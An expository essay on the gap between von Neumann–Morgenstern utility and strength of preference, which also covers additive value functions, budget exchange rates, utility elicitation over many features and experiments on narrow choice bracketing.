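The forum reader who wanted to compare 400 guaranteed pleasures with one day as a whale was asking for more than a ranking. Suppose this reader would give up exactly 400 small pleasures, on 400 separate days, for one whale day, but would want at least a 1/100 chance of the whale day in exchange for one sure pleasure. If a small pleasure has a utility of 1 and a normal day 0, the whale day has a VNM utility of 100. The 400 is the rate at which the reader trades one sure thing for another, and no axiom requires this rate to equal the VNM utility.

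*Pinpointing Utility* raises the same issue about years of life. If each extra year adds the same VNM utility, a person must accept a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling their remaining lifespan and a 40% chance of immediate death, since 0.6 × 2 is more than 1. Many people would refuse, including some who think every year is equally worth having. The post argues that an argument for the equal worth of years is irrelevant to VNM utility unless it is also an argument about gambles.

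The older tradition used one number to value both sure sums and gambles. *Expected Utility*, an anniversary survey of the theory, quotes a 1728 letter in which the mathematician Gabriel Cramer wrote that people with common sense value money by the utility they can obtain from it. He suggested the square root of a gain as its utility. On this scale, the St. Petersburg gamble is worth about $6 if its prizes are in dollars. Cramer assumed that a number describing the benefit of a sure sum is also the right number to average in a gamble.

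Von Neumann and Morgenstern's example of the three drinks makes a similar assumption if a "stronger" preference means anything beyond the choice itself. Suppose someone's enjoyment of milk, coffee and tea is 0, 4 and 10, and they dislike risk, with VNM utilities equal to the square roots of these numbers: 0, 2 and about 3.2. They choose a sure coffee over an even chance of tea or milk, because the chance has an expected utility of only about 1.6. By the test in the example, their preference for coffee over milk is stronger than their preference for tea over coffee. But they gain less enjoyment in going from milk to coffee (4) than from coffee to tea (6).

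Daniel Ellsberg distinguished two meanings of utility in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954). Nineteenth-century economists meant the satisfaction a person gets from a good, while VNM utility is derived from choices among gambles. Since the two are measured differently, there is no reason to expect one to be a rescaling of the other. William Baumol wrote in 1958, in a passage quoted by Econlib, that in the older economists' sense the VNM index "turns out to be just an ordinal measure". For example, applying the exponential function to every gamble's expected utility would leave the ranking of gambles unchanged. The scale is cardinal only because we require a gamble's number to be the probability-weighted average of its prizes' numbers.

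In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed several common fallacies about VNM utility. One is to think that a person prefers a gamble because it has a higher expected utility, when the utilities are derived from the person's preferences. Another, close to the forum reader's proposal to subtract something for risk, is to recommend one of two gambles with the same expected utility because its utilities vary less. Suppose four outcomes have utilities of 10, 6, 4 and 0. A coin toss between 6 and 4 has an expected utility of 5, and so does a coin toss between 10 and 0. Anyone who prefers the first toss doesn't have these utilities. Luce and Raiffa also reject the inference that someone with these utilities wants a change from 0 to 4 more than a change from 4 to 6.

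Savage shared their suspicion. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, cites his warning against confusing VNM utility with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations". Quiggin adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal scale had any normative significance.

The other reading still appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, which describes an outcome's utility as measuring how much it is preferred, or preferable, to the alternatives. One argument for this reading is that if a scale of strength already counts everything that matters to a person in an outcome, including worry and disappointment, it is hard to see what reason they could have for accepting a lower average on that scale. Broome calls a version of this view Bernoulli's hypothesis, after Daniel Bernoulli, who published a theory like Cramer's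 in 1738. But it is an additional claim about which attitudes to risk are reasonable, because the VNM axioms permit both Nora's caution and Mia's boldness.

*The Ordinal Utility Under Uncertainty and the Measure of Risk Aversion* includes a theorem that if an agent has both a VNM utility and a measure of preference intensity, the utility is an increasing function of the intensity measure. This result is fairly weak, and we'd expect it because both scales must rank sure outcomes the same way.

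### Separating the two

If we can measure the strength of preference independently, we can work out how much of a person's caution comes from their attitude to risk. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, point out that conventional measures of risk attitude mix the two. In the published version, *Relative Risk Aversion* (1982), they base a new measure on a comparison of a person's VNM utility, u, with their strength-of-preference function, v. Write u(x) = f(v(x)) for an amount of money x. Differentiating twice gives

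−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′·(−f″/f′)

The left side is the standard measure of risk aversion. The term −v″/v′ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to the person when no gamble is involved. The ratio −f″/f′ is the person's relative risk aversion, which is zero if u and v differ only in their zero point and unit.

Suppose a person's v is the square root of their wealth and their u is its logarithm. They face an even chance of ending up with $100 or $400, which averages $250. If they averaged the square roots, 10 and 20, they would get 15 and find the gamble as good as $225 for certain. But they average the logarithms, so they find it as good as only $200 for certain. Of the $50 they would give up to avoid the gamble, we can attribute $25 to the declining value of each extra dollar and $25 to their attitude to risk.

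An economist who saw only the gambles would observe the $50 but could not divide it. This doesn't matter for most predictions, because u alone determines which gambles the person takes. It matters if we use the answers for another purpose, such as deciding how much a sure $100 would benefit the person. This limit also makes the forum complaint reasonable as a complaint about language, because "500 sandwiches better" sounds like a statement about v.

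### A scale from sure trades

It is less clear how to measure v. One way is to ask people how strongly they feel, but economists since the early twentieth century have preferred evidence from choices, and have mostly concluded that choices among sure things reveal only how people rank them. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) credit the philosopher Patrick Suppes with the main departure from this view. Suppes took utility to represent differences in preference, but still relied on choices as evidence for it. Trades between goods could provide such evidence.

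The economist Gérard Debreu worked out when trades are enough in *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (1960). For three or more goods that matter to the agent, with every group preferentially independent of the rest, he proved that a sum ranks sure bundles if the amounts vary continuously and the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous:

v(x₁, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ)

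We can choose the zero for each good and one unit for all of them, and the agent's trades determine everything else. The result is a riskless value function, because we construct it without lotteries. In 1964, Luce and the statistician John Tukey developed a related theory called conjoint measurement.

Mia, Leo and Nora have the same riskless value function because they would all make the same trades. To construct it, we can use the difference between one sandwich and two as a measuring rod and look for changes in money that exactly compensate for it:

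- One sandwich and $2 is as good as two sandwiches and $1.
- One sandwich and $4 is as good as two sandwiches and $2.
- One sandwich and $8 is as good as two sandwiches and $4.

Going from $1 to $2, from $2 to $4 and from $4 to $8 therefore makes up for the same loss each time. We can give $1, $2, $4 and $8 the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so that each doubling adds 1. We get the same scale if we measure with a larger difference, such as the one between one sandwich and four. The equal steps then run from $1 to $4 to $16, which have the values 0, 2 and 4. If the steps measured with one difference were inconsistent with those measured with the other, there would be no additive scale.

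With only two goods, preferential independence doesn't guarantee this agreement, so we need one more condition. Mia finds four sandwiches and $1 as good as two sandwiches and $2, and two sandwiches and $8 as good as sixteen sandwiches and $1. If values add up, we can add the two equations and cancel what appears on both sides, so four sandwiches and $8 must be as good as sixteen sandwiches and $2. They are for Mia, because 4 × 8 and 16 × 2 are both 32. An agent with continuous preferences that always pass this kind of test has an additive scale even for two goods.

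Equal steps on this scale compensate for the same loss, but treating them as equal strengths of preference is an interpretation. A person might give up the same amount for either of two improvements and still insist that one excites them more. The scale also doesn't determine how people value gambles. If each of the three people has one sandwich and an even chance of $2 or $8, Mia finds the gamble as good as a sure $5, Leo as good as $4 and Nora as good as $3.20.

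Keeney and Raiffa proved that very little is missing in some cases. Their theorem, in the published version of their textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), concerns an agent who has both a VNM utility and an additive riskless value function v over continuous amounts of the goods. If at least one good is also utility independent of the rest, then apart from its zero and unit the VNM utility must be one of

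−e^(−cv), v, or e^(cv)

where c is a positive constant.

To see why, let money be the good that is utility independent, and let f be the function that turns v into VNM utility. Extra sandwiches add some fixed amount b to the value of every prize in a lottery over money. This must not change how the agent ranks such lotteries, so the utilities before and after can differ only in their zero and unit:

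f(a + b) = g(b) + h(b)·f(a)

where a is the value of a prize before the extra sandwiches. In other words, the agent's attitude to risk has to be the same all along the value scale, as it was along the scale of wealth for a person with exponential utility. Among continuous increasing functions, only straight lines and exponentials have this property.

Leo's utility is the linear case, and Mia's and Nora's are the two exponentials. If we measure v in doublings, Mia's utility is 2^v and Nora's is −2^(−v). We can tell which case applies, and find c, by asking each person one question about a gamble. What chance of four sandwiches and $4, with one sandwich and $1 otherwise, would be as good as two sandwiches and $2 for sure? Mia says 20%, Leo says 50% and Nora says 80%. Together with the sure trades, each person's answer determines how they would choose among all gambles over sandwiches and money.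 If no good is utility independent of the others, f could be any other increasing function and we would need to ask many more questions.

Some field evidence suggests that the two scales differ. Smidts (1997), in *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, measured both for 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices, and repeated the measurements a year later. The results clearly rejected a linear relationship in favour of an exponential one. The theorem about bundles doesn't predict this, because the farmers were evaluating only a price, but an exponential relationship does mean that relative risk aversion is constant along the scale of strength. The finding also counts against reading VNM utility as strength of preference.

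### Exchange rates from a budget

Sure trade-offs also produce numbers when an agent has a limited budget, as *Pinpointing Utility* suggested they might. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) used this to argue for consistent exchange rates.

His example comes from an experiment published in 2000. Participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old or on the hospital's other needs, such as better equipment. Most were angry with him for even considering the question. But better equipment presumably saves lives too, so refusing to compare the options doesn't protect anyone.

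Suppose a hospital pays $500,000 to save one life but declines to save another for $100,000. If it had done the reverse, it would have saved the same number of people and had $400,000 left over, perhaps enough to save several more. A hospital that saves as many lives as its budget allows will never make this mistake. In the simplest case, an observer can then find a price per life below which the hospital accepts every option and above which it rejects every option. This holds even if Robert values money only for what else it could do.

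If the hospital can divide its spending finely, calculus gives the exact price. Suppose spending $a million on one department saves 12√a people, and spending $b million on a second saves 16√b. Another million would then save about 6/√a people in the first department or 8/√b in the second. If these numbers differ, the hospital can save more people by moving money to the department with the higher number, so the best plan makes them equal. With a budget of $25 million, it should spend $9 million on the first and $16 million on the second. This saves 100 people, and the last life saved in either department costs $500,000. An even split would save only about 99, because saving another life would then cost about $589,000 in the first department and $442,000 in the second.

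The argument holds even if Robert doesn't value all lives equally. He may care more about children than about old people, in which case the total number of lives saved isn't his goal. Suppose he moves money in one department, saving two more children and eight fewer old people, and in another department twice gives up saving one child to save two old people. Overall, he has saved the same number of children and four fewer old people. Whatever he thinks a child's life is worth relative to an old person's, he would have done better to leave the money where it was.

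The same reasoning applies to any goods that someone can trade. Suppose a person would sell a sandwich for anything over $2 at one stall and pay up to $5 for an identical one at another. They might sell theirs for $3 and buy another for $4, ending up with an identical sandwich and one dollar less. To rule out such losses, the person's rates for trading small amounts have to agree across all the stalls. The goods can even be tickets, such as "a sandwich if it rains" and "a dollar if it is sunny". A consistent person then has a rate for each ticket, but as with the shoppers in Ohio and Osaka, the rates may not reveal the person's beliefs.

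### How far the rates reach

The choices someone makes within a budget often determine only a range of prices. Yudkowsky describes a case in which Robert accepts every option below $500,000 per life saved and rejects every option above $600,000, with no options in between. His choices fit any price between those two figures, and he may never have thought of a number.

If the options are large, the best choices may not fit a single price per life. Suppose a hospital has $1 million and three programmes to choose from. One costs $600,000 and saves seven people, and the other two cost $500,000 each and save five people each. The hospital saves the most people by funding the two $500,000 programmes, which save ten people at $100,000 each. It therefore turns down the larger programme, which would save seven people at about $86,000 each. This isn't a mistake, because it can't afford the larger programme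 together with either of the others. The hospital that paid $500,000 and declined to pay $100,000 can't be defended this way, because the option it declined was the cheaper one.

The price also depends on the budget. If the hospital with two departments has $100 million instead of $25 million, it should spend $36 million on one department and $64 million on the other, which saves 200 people. The last life saved then costs $1 million, twice as much as before, although the hospital still wants only to save as many people as it can. So if one efficient hospital pays up to $500,000 to save a life and another pays up to $1 million, we can't infer that the second cares more about its patients.

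For similar reasons, the argument from wasted money requires a person's rates to agree at any one set of holdings, but the rates can change when the holdings do. Mia will trade at $6 per sandwich when she has two sandwiches and $12, but at about $2.67 when she has three sandwiches and $8. She loses nothing by this, because all her rates come from one ranking of bundles. Getting from this local agreement to a utility function over all possible bundles takes further assumptions.

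Yudkowsky says that his demonstrations are not real proofs but are meant to give an idea of the theorems behind them. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes that the theorems support the conclusion, arguing that no theorem shows that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility must use a dominated strategy, meaning one that another available strategy beats. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid waste by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. A hospital board might be unable to say how many old people's lives are worth one child's, and pick one of the many plans that waste nothing. An accountant could still calculate an exchange rate from the plan, but that rate would not reflect a preference the board holds.

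The rates from a budget are also not yet VNM utilities. After finding consistent prices for fruit, Yudkowsky uses them as utilities and multiplies them by probabilities. But someone who would always trade one orange for two apples may still refuse to give up an apple for an even chance of an orange, just as Nora refused the coin toss that Mia took. Using prices as utilities is usually safe for small amounts. If u = f(v) and both functions are smooth, a small change in v changes u by f′(v) times as much, whatever f is. So near a person's present holdings, every small good has a VNM utility proportional to its price in sure trades. With two sandwiches and $12, Mia, Leo and Nora would all prefer an even chance of a hundredth of a sandwich to a sure 2 cents, because the chance is worth about 3 cents to them.

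With larger stakes, the budget no longer determines the choice. Two hospitals might both spend their money perfectly and pay the same price for the last life saved, yet choose differently between a treatment that will certainly save 100 people and one with an even chance of saving 50 or 160.

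## How can the value of a limited good be found in practice?

nyan_sandwich conceded that expected marginal values also cause trouble once somebody actually has to find one. One reason is the number of backgrounds. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no features of a day matter to a person, such as whether they have a sandwich, whether it is sunny and whether they are hungry. These combine into 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, outcomes. The value of a sandwich is then an average of 524,288 differences, one for each combination of the other nineteen features. A person who judged one outcome every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would need about a year to judge them all. With thirty features, they would need about a thousand years.

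If the features are additively independent, the person needs only twenty weights, one for each feature, and the weight of a sandwich is its value in every background. Most people's preferences presumably fall between these extremes.

### Small overlapping groups

A sandwich may be worth more to a hungry person, or on a sunny day, without its value depending on the other seventeen features. Bacchus and Grove study utilities of this kind, which are sums over small groups of features that can overlap:

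u = f(sandwich, hunger) + g(sandwich, sun) + h(hunger, long walk) + …

If we give a utility of 0 to the day on which all twenty answers are "no", the number of other utilities, weights and interaction terms a person needs is:

| Which features interact | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| Any combination | 1,048,575 |
| Any two, but never three or more together | 210 |
| Each feature with the next one in a chain | 39 |
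| None | 20 |

Small groups also make it easier to value a single good. Suppose a sandwich adds 0.1 to the utility of a rainy day when the person isn't hungry, 0.4 more if they are hungry and 0.2 more if it is sunny. If the chance of hunger is 60%, the chance of sun is 50% and getting the sandwich changes neither, its expected marginal value is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.44. The person needs two probabilities instead of half a million, and the value is the same whether or not hunger and sun tend to occur together.

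We can extend the sun-and-sandwich test to check that three features, such as sun, a sandwich and hunger, interact only in pairs. One lottery gives equal chances of a day with none of these features, only sun and a sandwich, only sun and hunger, or only a sandwich and hunger. The other gives equal chances of a day with only sun, only a sandwich, only hunger, or all three. For any two of the features, both lotteries give a 25% chance each of having both, neither, only the first or only the second. A person whose utility is a sum over pairs must therefore be indifferent between the lotteries. Bacchus and Grove prove more generally that a utility function splits into a sum over certain groups of features exactly when the agent is indifferent between any two lotteries that give the same probabilities within each group.

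People would find it hard to judge directly whether they satisfy such a condition for twenty features. Bacchus and Grove suggest asking about two features at a time and linking them in a network if the person still cares whether they come together once everything else is fixed. The groups are the largest sets in which every feature is linked to every other. This method sometimes produces larger groups than necessary, because three features that interact only in pairs form the same triangle as three that all interact together.

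Expected utility can still be hard to calculate when the utility function takes few numbers to specify. If utility is a sum of terms that each depend on one group of features, an agent can calculate expected utility from the probabilities within each group. A product of one-feature utilities also takes few numbers to specify, but its expected value generally depends on the joint probabilities of all the features.

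### Asking about one group at a time

The person still has to supply the numbers, and when groups overlap, the numbers for one group have no meaning on their own. Suppose hunger lowers utility by 2 and appears in one table with sandwiches and in another with long walks. We can put the −2 in either table. If we put it in the sandwich table, that table gives −1.5 to being hungry with a sandwich and 0 to having neither hunger nor a sandwich. If we put it in the walk table, the sandwich table gives 0.5 and 0, which reverses the order, although the utility of every complete day is the same. Either way, a sandwich adds 0.5 to a hungry person's rainy day.

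Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) avoid this problem in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* by asking about gambles within one group while holding its neighbours fixed. The neighbours of hunger and sandwiches are sun and long walks, because each shares a table with hunger or sandwiches. We could therefore ask the person to imagine a rainy day without a walk, and a gamble that leaves them either not hungry with a sandwich or hungry without one. We then ask what chance of the first outcome would make the gamble as good as being hungry with a sandwich for sure. On the numbers above, the gamble's outcomes have utilities of 0.1 and −2, and the sure outcome has a utility of −1.5, so the answer is about 24%. The answer doesn't depend on the other sixteen features, so the question needn't mention them.

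The answers give each group its own scale. Combining the scales also requires the person to compare some complete outcomes, but Braziunas and Boutilier need at most two such comparisons for each group.

They tested a version of the method on a car-rental problem with 26 features and 61,917,364,224 possible configurations. The utility function had 13 groups of at most five features, which reduced the task to finding 378 numbers. Their program asked yes-or-no questions about local gambles, each time choosing the question with the largest expected improvement in the final choice of car. Fifty of these questions cut the loss from choosing a car with incomplete information by at least half. Random questions cut it by at most a fifth, even after 100.

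No people took part in this test. The program computed the answers to its questions from randomly generated utility functions, and the researchers assumed they already knew the groups and the common scale. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) develops a related method that also uses questions about complete outcomes. Finding the groups and testing the method on people were left for future work.

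### What can a person leave out?

A person choosing lunch needs the utilities of only the days their options might lead to, not of every possible day. In *Models of Decision-Making* (2015), the philosopher Paul Weirich defends simplifying further by comparing only part of what each option leads to. The outcomes of a person's options usually have much in common, and the person can set the common part aside if it contributes separately to utility.

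The reason is simple if we write the utility of an outcome as a sum:

u = c + r

where c is the contribution of whatever the choice affects and r that of everything else. If r has the same expected value whichever option the person takes, it cancels when they subtract one option's expected utility from another's. Someone deciding between soup and a sandwich can therefore ignore their childhood and the state of their pension, however much these matter to them.

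Someone valuing a sandwich can't ignore their hunger if it makes the sandwich more valuable, even though their choice of lunch doesn't affect whether they are hungry now.

Weirich's justification assumes that the person knows what the options have in common. In *Defeasible Decisions*, Loui (2013) proposes that someone who doesn't know this start with a small model and enlarge it as more considerations come to mind. Each calculation is a defeasible argument, which supports a choice until a better-informed argument defeats it.

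In Loui's example, he is deciding whether to rent an Alfa Romeo or an economy car. The economy car has a utility of 2, and there is a 40% chance that his department will pay for the Alfa. Considering only the expense and the pleasure of driving, he gives the Alfa a utility of 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't. The Alfa's expected utility is 3.4, so he should rent it. Then he considers how his chairman will react, and lowers the two utilities to 8 and −4. The Alfa's expected utility is now 0.8, so he should rent the economy car.

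This kind of reversal can't happen in Savage's small worlds. If Loui's first numbers had been averages of Savage's kind, they would have included the chairman's likely reaction, and spelling it out would not have changed the total. By Weirich's standard, Loui should have included the reaction from the start, because it depends on which car he rents. But people can't apply either method to a possibility that hasn't occurred to them.

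Loui assumes by default that the values of separate considerations add up, and corrects the total when he knows of an exception. If smoking contributes −20 and cancer −50, the default for both is −70, but someone who thinks the combination is worth −60 can enter that number instead. *Pinpointing Utility* similarly recommends keeping a general rule until a counterexample turns up, then refining it.

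It is unclear when to stop adding considerations. Loui imagines telephoning Howard Raiffa from San Francisco airport for help with the car. Raiffa asks for every relevant consideration, then only for the important ones, and Loui asks how important they have to be. Raiffa could answer by modeling the expected loss from leaving each consideration out. But that model would also leave things out, and somebody would have to decide whether to improve it. Loui prefers to begin with what comes to mind and act on the best argument available when time runs out. The resulting choice may be poor, but Loui accepts that at some level people have to accept some risk.

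### Many choices at once

Even someone who knew all their utilities might not be able to use them. A shopper who picks one of two items from each of twenty shelves can fill a basket in over a million ways, although a list of the items would have only forty lines. Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which expected utility maximisers could handle such problems in a reasonable time. He calls a person's choices tractable if a computer could make them in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the list's length. This standard is generous, since even the hundredth power would qualify.

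Camara's main theorem concerns people who don't mind which of their choices a benefit comes from, such as an investor who values income equally whichever asset it comes from. If such a person maximises expected utility and their choices are tractable, their utility must be a sum with a separate term for each choice. They will then choose as if they considered each choice separately, which is called narrow bracketing. An investor who meets these conditions and cares only about total income must be risk-neutral, because no curved function of the total can be written as such a sum.

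The proof shows that anyone who could quickly maximise a different utility of this type could also solve puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In one of these puzzles, a host has to settle many yes-or-no questions about a party. Each guest asks for two things and is happy if they get at least one. The host wants to maximise the chance that a guest picked at random is happy. Suppose two guests ask for music and a garden party, while the third asks for no music and an indoor party. If the host settles each question separately by majority vote, the party will have music in the garden, and only two guests will be happy. Music indoors would please all three. The best answers are easy to find for three guests, but no known method finds them quickly when there are many guests and questions.

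We can turn the puzzle into a choice between lotteries by treating each answer as a ticket that wins if the randomly picked guest asked for it. The host has a utility of 1 if at least one ticket wins and 0 otherwise, so the expected utility is the share of guests who are happy.

The theorem depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems can't be solved quickly even though we can quickly check a proposed answer. Nobody has proved this, but 88% of the theoretical computer scientists in a 2018 poll believed it. With a stronger conjecture, Camara extends the result to people for whom the source of a benefit matters. Their choices can interact only to a limited extent. For example, someone might plan whether to buy sunscreen and a winter coat separately for each place they could live, and then choose the place.

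Camara also considers people whose true goals don't have such a structure. For many of these goals, no tractable method that satisfies the VNM axioms can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result. But some tractable methods that violate the axioms can guarantee, say, half of it. So a person with limited time may do better by their own standards if they violate the axioms.

These results concern how the time required grows across all possible problems, so they don't make any particular choice impossible. For example, a person could memorise the best answer to one large problem. The difficulty arises when many choices combine. Comparing just two lotteries, such as the objector's $1 and 10% chance of $2, is computationally easy if the person can calculate the utility of each outcome.

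### What people do

People do often decide things separately, even when there are only two choices. Tversky and Kahneman asked participants in a 1981 study to imagine facing two decisions at the same time:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

*Revealing Choice Bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2020) reports that 73% of participants chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better at the same odds. When Tversky and Kahneman showed participants the two combined gambles, everyone chose the better one.

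*A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) explains this pattern with a model in which people find the sure amount each gamble is worth to them and then add those amounts. Suppose someone values a gain at its square root and a loss at minus its square root. Taken separately, a 25% chance of $1,000 is worth $62.50 to them, and a 75% chance of losing $1,000 is as bad as losing $562.50. They value the popular pair at $240 − $562.50, or −$322.50, and the better pair at $62.50 − $750, or −$687.50.

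Not everyone who decides separately makes this mistake. *Arbitraging Narrow Bracketers* (2021) identifies preferences for which deciding separately and deciding jointly always lead to the same choices. For example, a person with exponential utility of wealth can consider independent gambles over money one at a time. But such a person wouldn't choose the popular pair, because they would have to dislike risk to turn down the 25% chance of $1,000, which pays $250 on average, and like risk to prefer a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $750.

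In 2009, Matthew Rabin and the economist Georg Weizsäcker repeated the experiment with real and hypothetical payments. With real money, 28% of participants chose the worse pair and 11% the better one, and more chose the worse pair when the payments were hypothetical. Rabin and Weizsäcker also fitted their survey data with a model in which each person either combines the decisions fully or not at all, and estimated that 89% decide separately.

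Ellis and Freeman point out that these experiments can show that people fail to combine their choices, but not that they consider each one on its own. They designed a test of both. In laboratories at two locations in Canada, 99 people divided tokens between assets whose value depended on the roll of a die, and another 102 divided tokens between two anonymous people. Each person faced five rounds, some of which had two parts, and one round chosen at random determined the payment. The same part sometimes appeared in more than one round, and someone who considers each part on its own should make the same choice each time.

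In one round of the asset experiment, the first part offered ten tokens to split between two assets, one paying $1 per token on a roll of 1 to 3 and the other paying $1.20 per token on a roll of 4 to 6. The second part offered sixteen tokens to split between the same two results, with each token paying $1 if its result came up. Someone who splits the tokens equally in each part gets $13 on a low roll and $14 on a high one. They could guarantee $14 by putting all ten tokens from the first part on the high roll, and fourteen of the other sixteen on the low roll and two on the high one.

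Even when Ellis and Freeman allowed for one misplaced token, only 8 of the 99 people avoided wasting money in this way in both two-part rounds. In the experiment with anonymous recipients, 12 of 102 did. With the same allowance, 44 of the 99 and 54 of the 102 made consistent choices whenever a part reappeared. Random choices would be that consistent only 0.4% of the time.

A third experiment used imaginary apples and oranges and gave people a formula for exactly how much each combination would pay, so their tastes couldn't explain their choices. In the published version, Ellis and Freeman (2024) found that across the three experiments, 40–43% of people passed the tests for deciding separately, 0–16% passed the tests for combining, and many passed neither. They also matched each person to the best of three models, adjusting for how precise the models' predictions are. Separate decisions fitted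 74% of people best, combined decisions 13%, and something in between 6%.

These results are good evidence that people, at least in laboratories, value limited outcomes without working out how they combine with other outcomes. They don't show that this is rational. Anyone who prefers more money to less has a reason to avoid the worse pair, and Tversky and Kahneman's participants seem to have agreed once they saw the totals. Camara's theorem doesn't justify the choice either, because there are only four combinations to compare.

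Deciding separately may still be a good general policy, despite the $10 loss in one experiment. Somebody with a hundred pending decisions would have 4,950 pairs to check, and checking most of them might change nothing. The policy is worthwhile if the effort it saves is worth more than the occasional loss, but the experiments didn't measure that effort. Ellis and Freeman suggest that people may not know how to combine their choices, may not realise that combining them earns more, or may decide separately to keep things simple. Only in the last case would people be deliberately giving up money to save effort, and their experiments weren't designed to distinguish between the three explanations.
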